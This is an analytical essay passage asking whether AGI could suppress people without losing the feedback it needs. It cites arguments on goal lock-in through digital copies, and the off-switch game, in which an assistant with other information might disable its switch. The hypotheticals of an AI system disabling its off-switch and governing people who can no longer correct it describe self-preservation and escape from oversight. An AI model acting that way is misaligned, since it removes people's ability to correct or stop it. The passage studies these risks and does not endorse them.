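The strongest challenge to the claim that suppression harms the suppressor concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals almost perfectly, and to build institutions that competently pursue those goals for millions of years or longer. An AI system can keep many digital copies of its goals and repair any copy that changes,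 whereas a human ruler dies and his successors may want something else.

If they are right, a ruler or an AI system might silence everybody else and still perform well by its own standards. It could run its own sensors, do its own research and use millions of AI workers in place of frightened officials. However good its model of the world, it would still need feedback to notice crop failures and broken machines, but none of the results from control theory require any of that feedback to come from people.

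One reply is that copies of a system may share its mistakes. Suppose nine copies each get a question wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only about 0.09% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, no better than a single copy. Keeping exact copies protects the system's goals from random damage, but it also preserves any mistaken belief. People who think differently might notice the mistake. A capable system could also look for it by building varied models and testing their predictions against events, so this reply establishes a need for independent checks, but not necessarily human ones.

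Human reports are harder to replace when the system's goal depends on what people want. In the off-switch game, the assistant values the human's decision because it has no other way to learn whether she would like the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is an important limitation. An assistant with another source of information might disable the switch, learn from that source what she wants, and then decide whether to go ahead. A far more capable system might predict people's wishes from their behaviour better than they could describe them. But people who fear the system may change their behaviour as well as their words, and the system would then learn from the same distorted evidence that misleads a dictator.

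If the system's goal does not depend on what people want, it can misjudge their wishes without losing anything, unless they can still interfere with its plans. The people it governs would still suffer from its decisions and could no longer make it reconsider.
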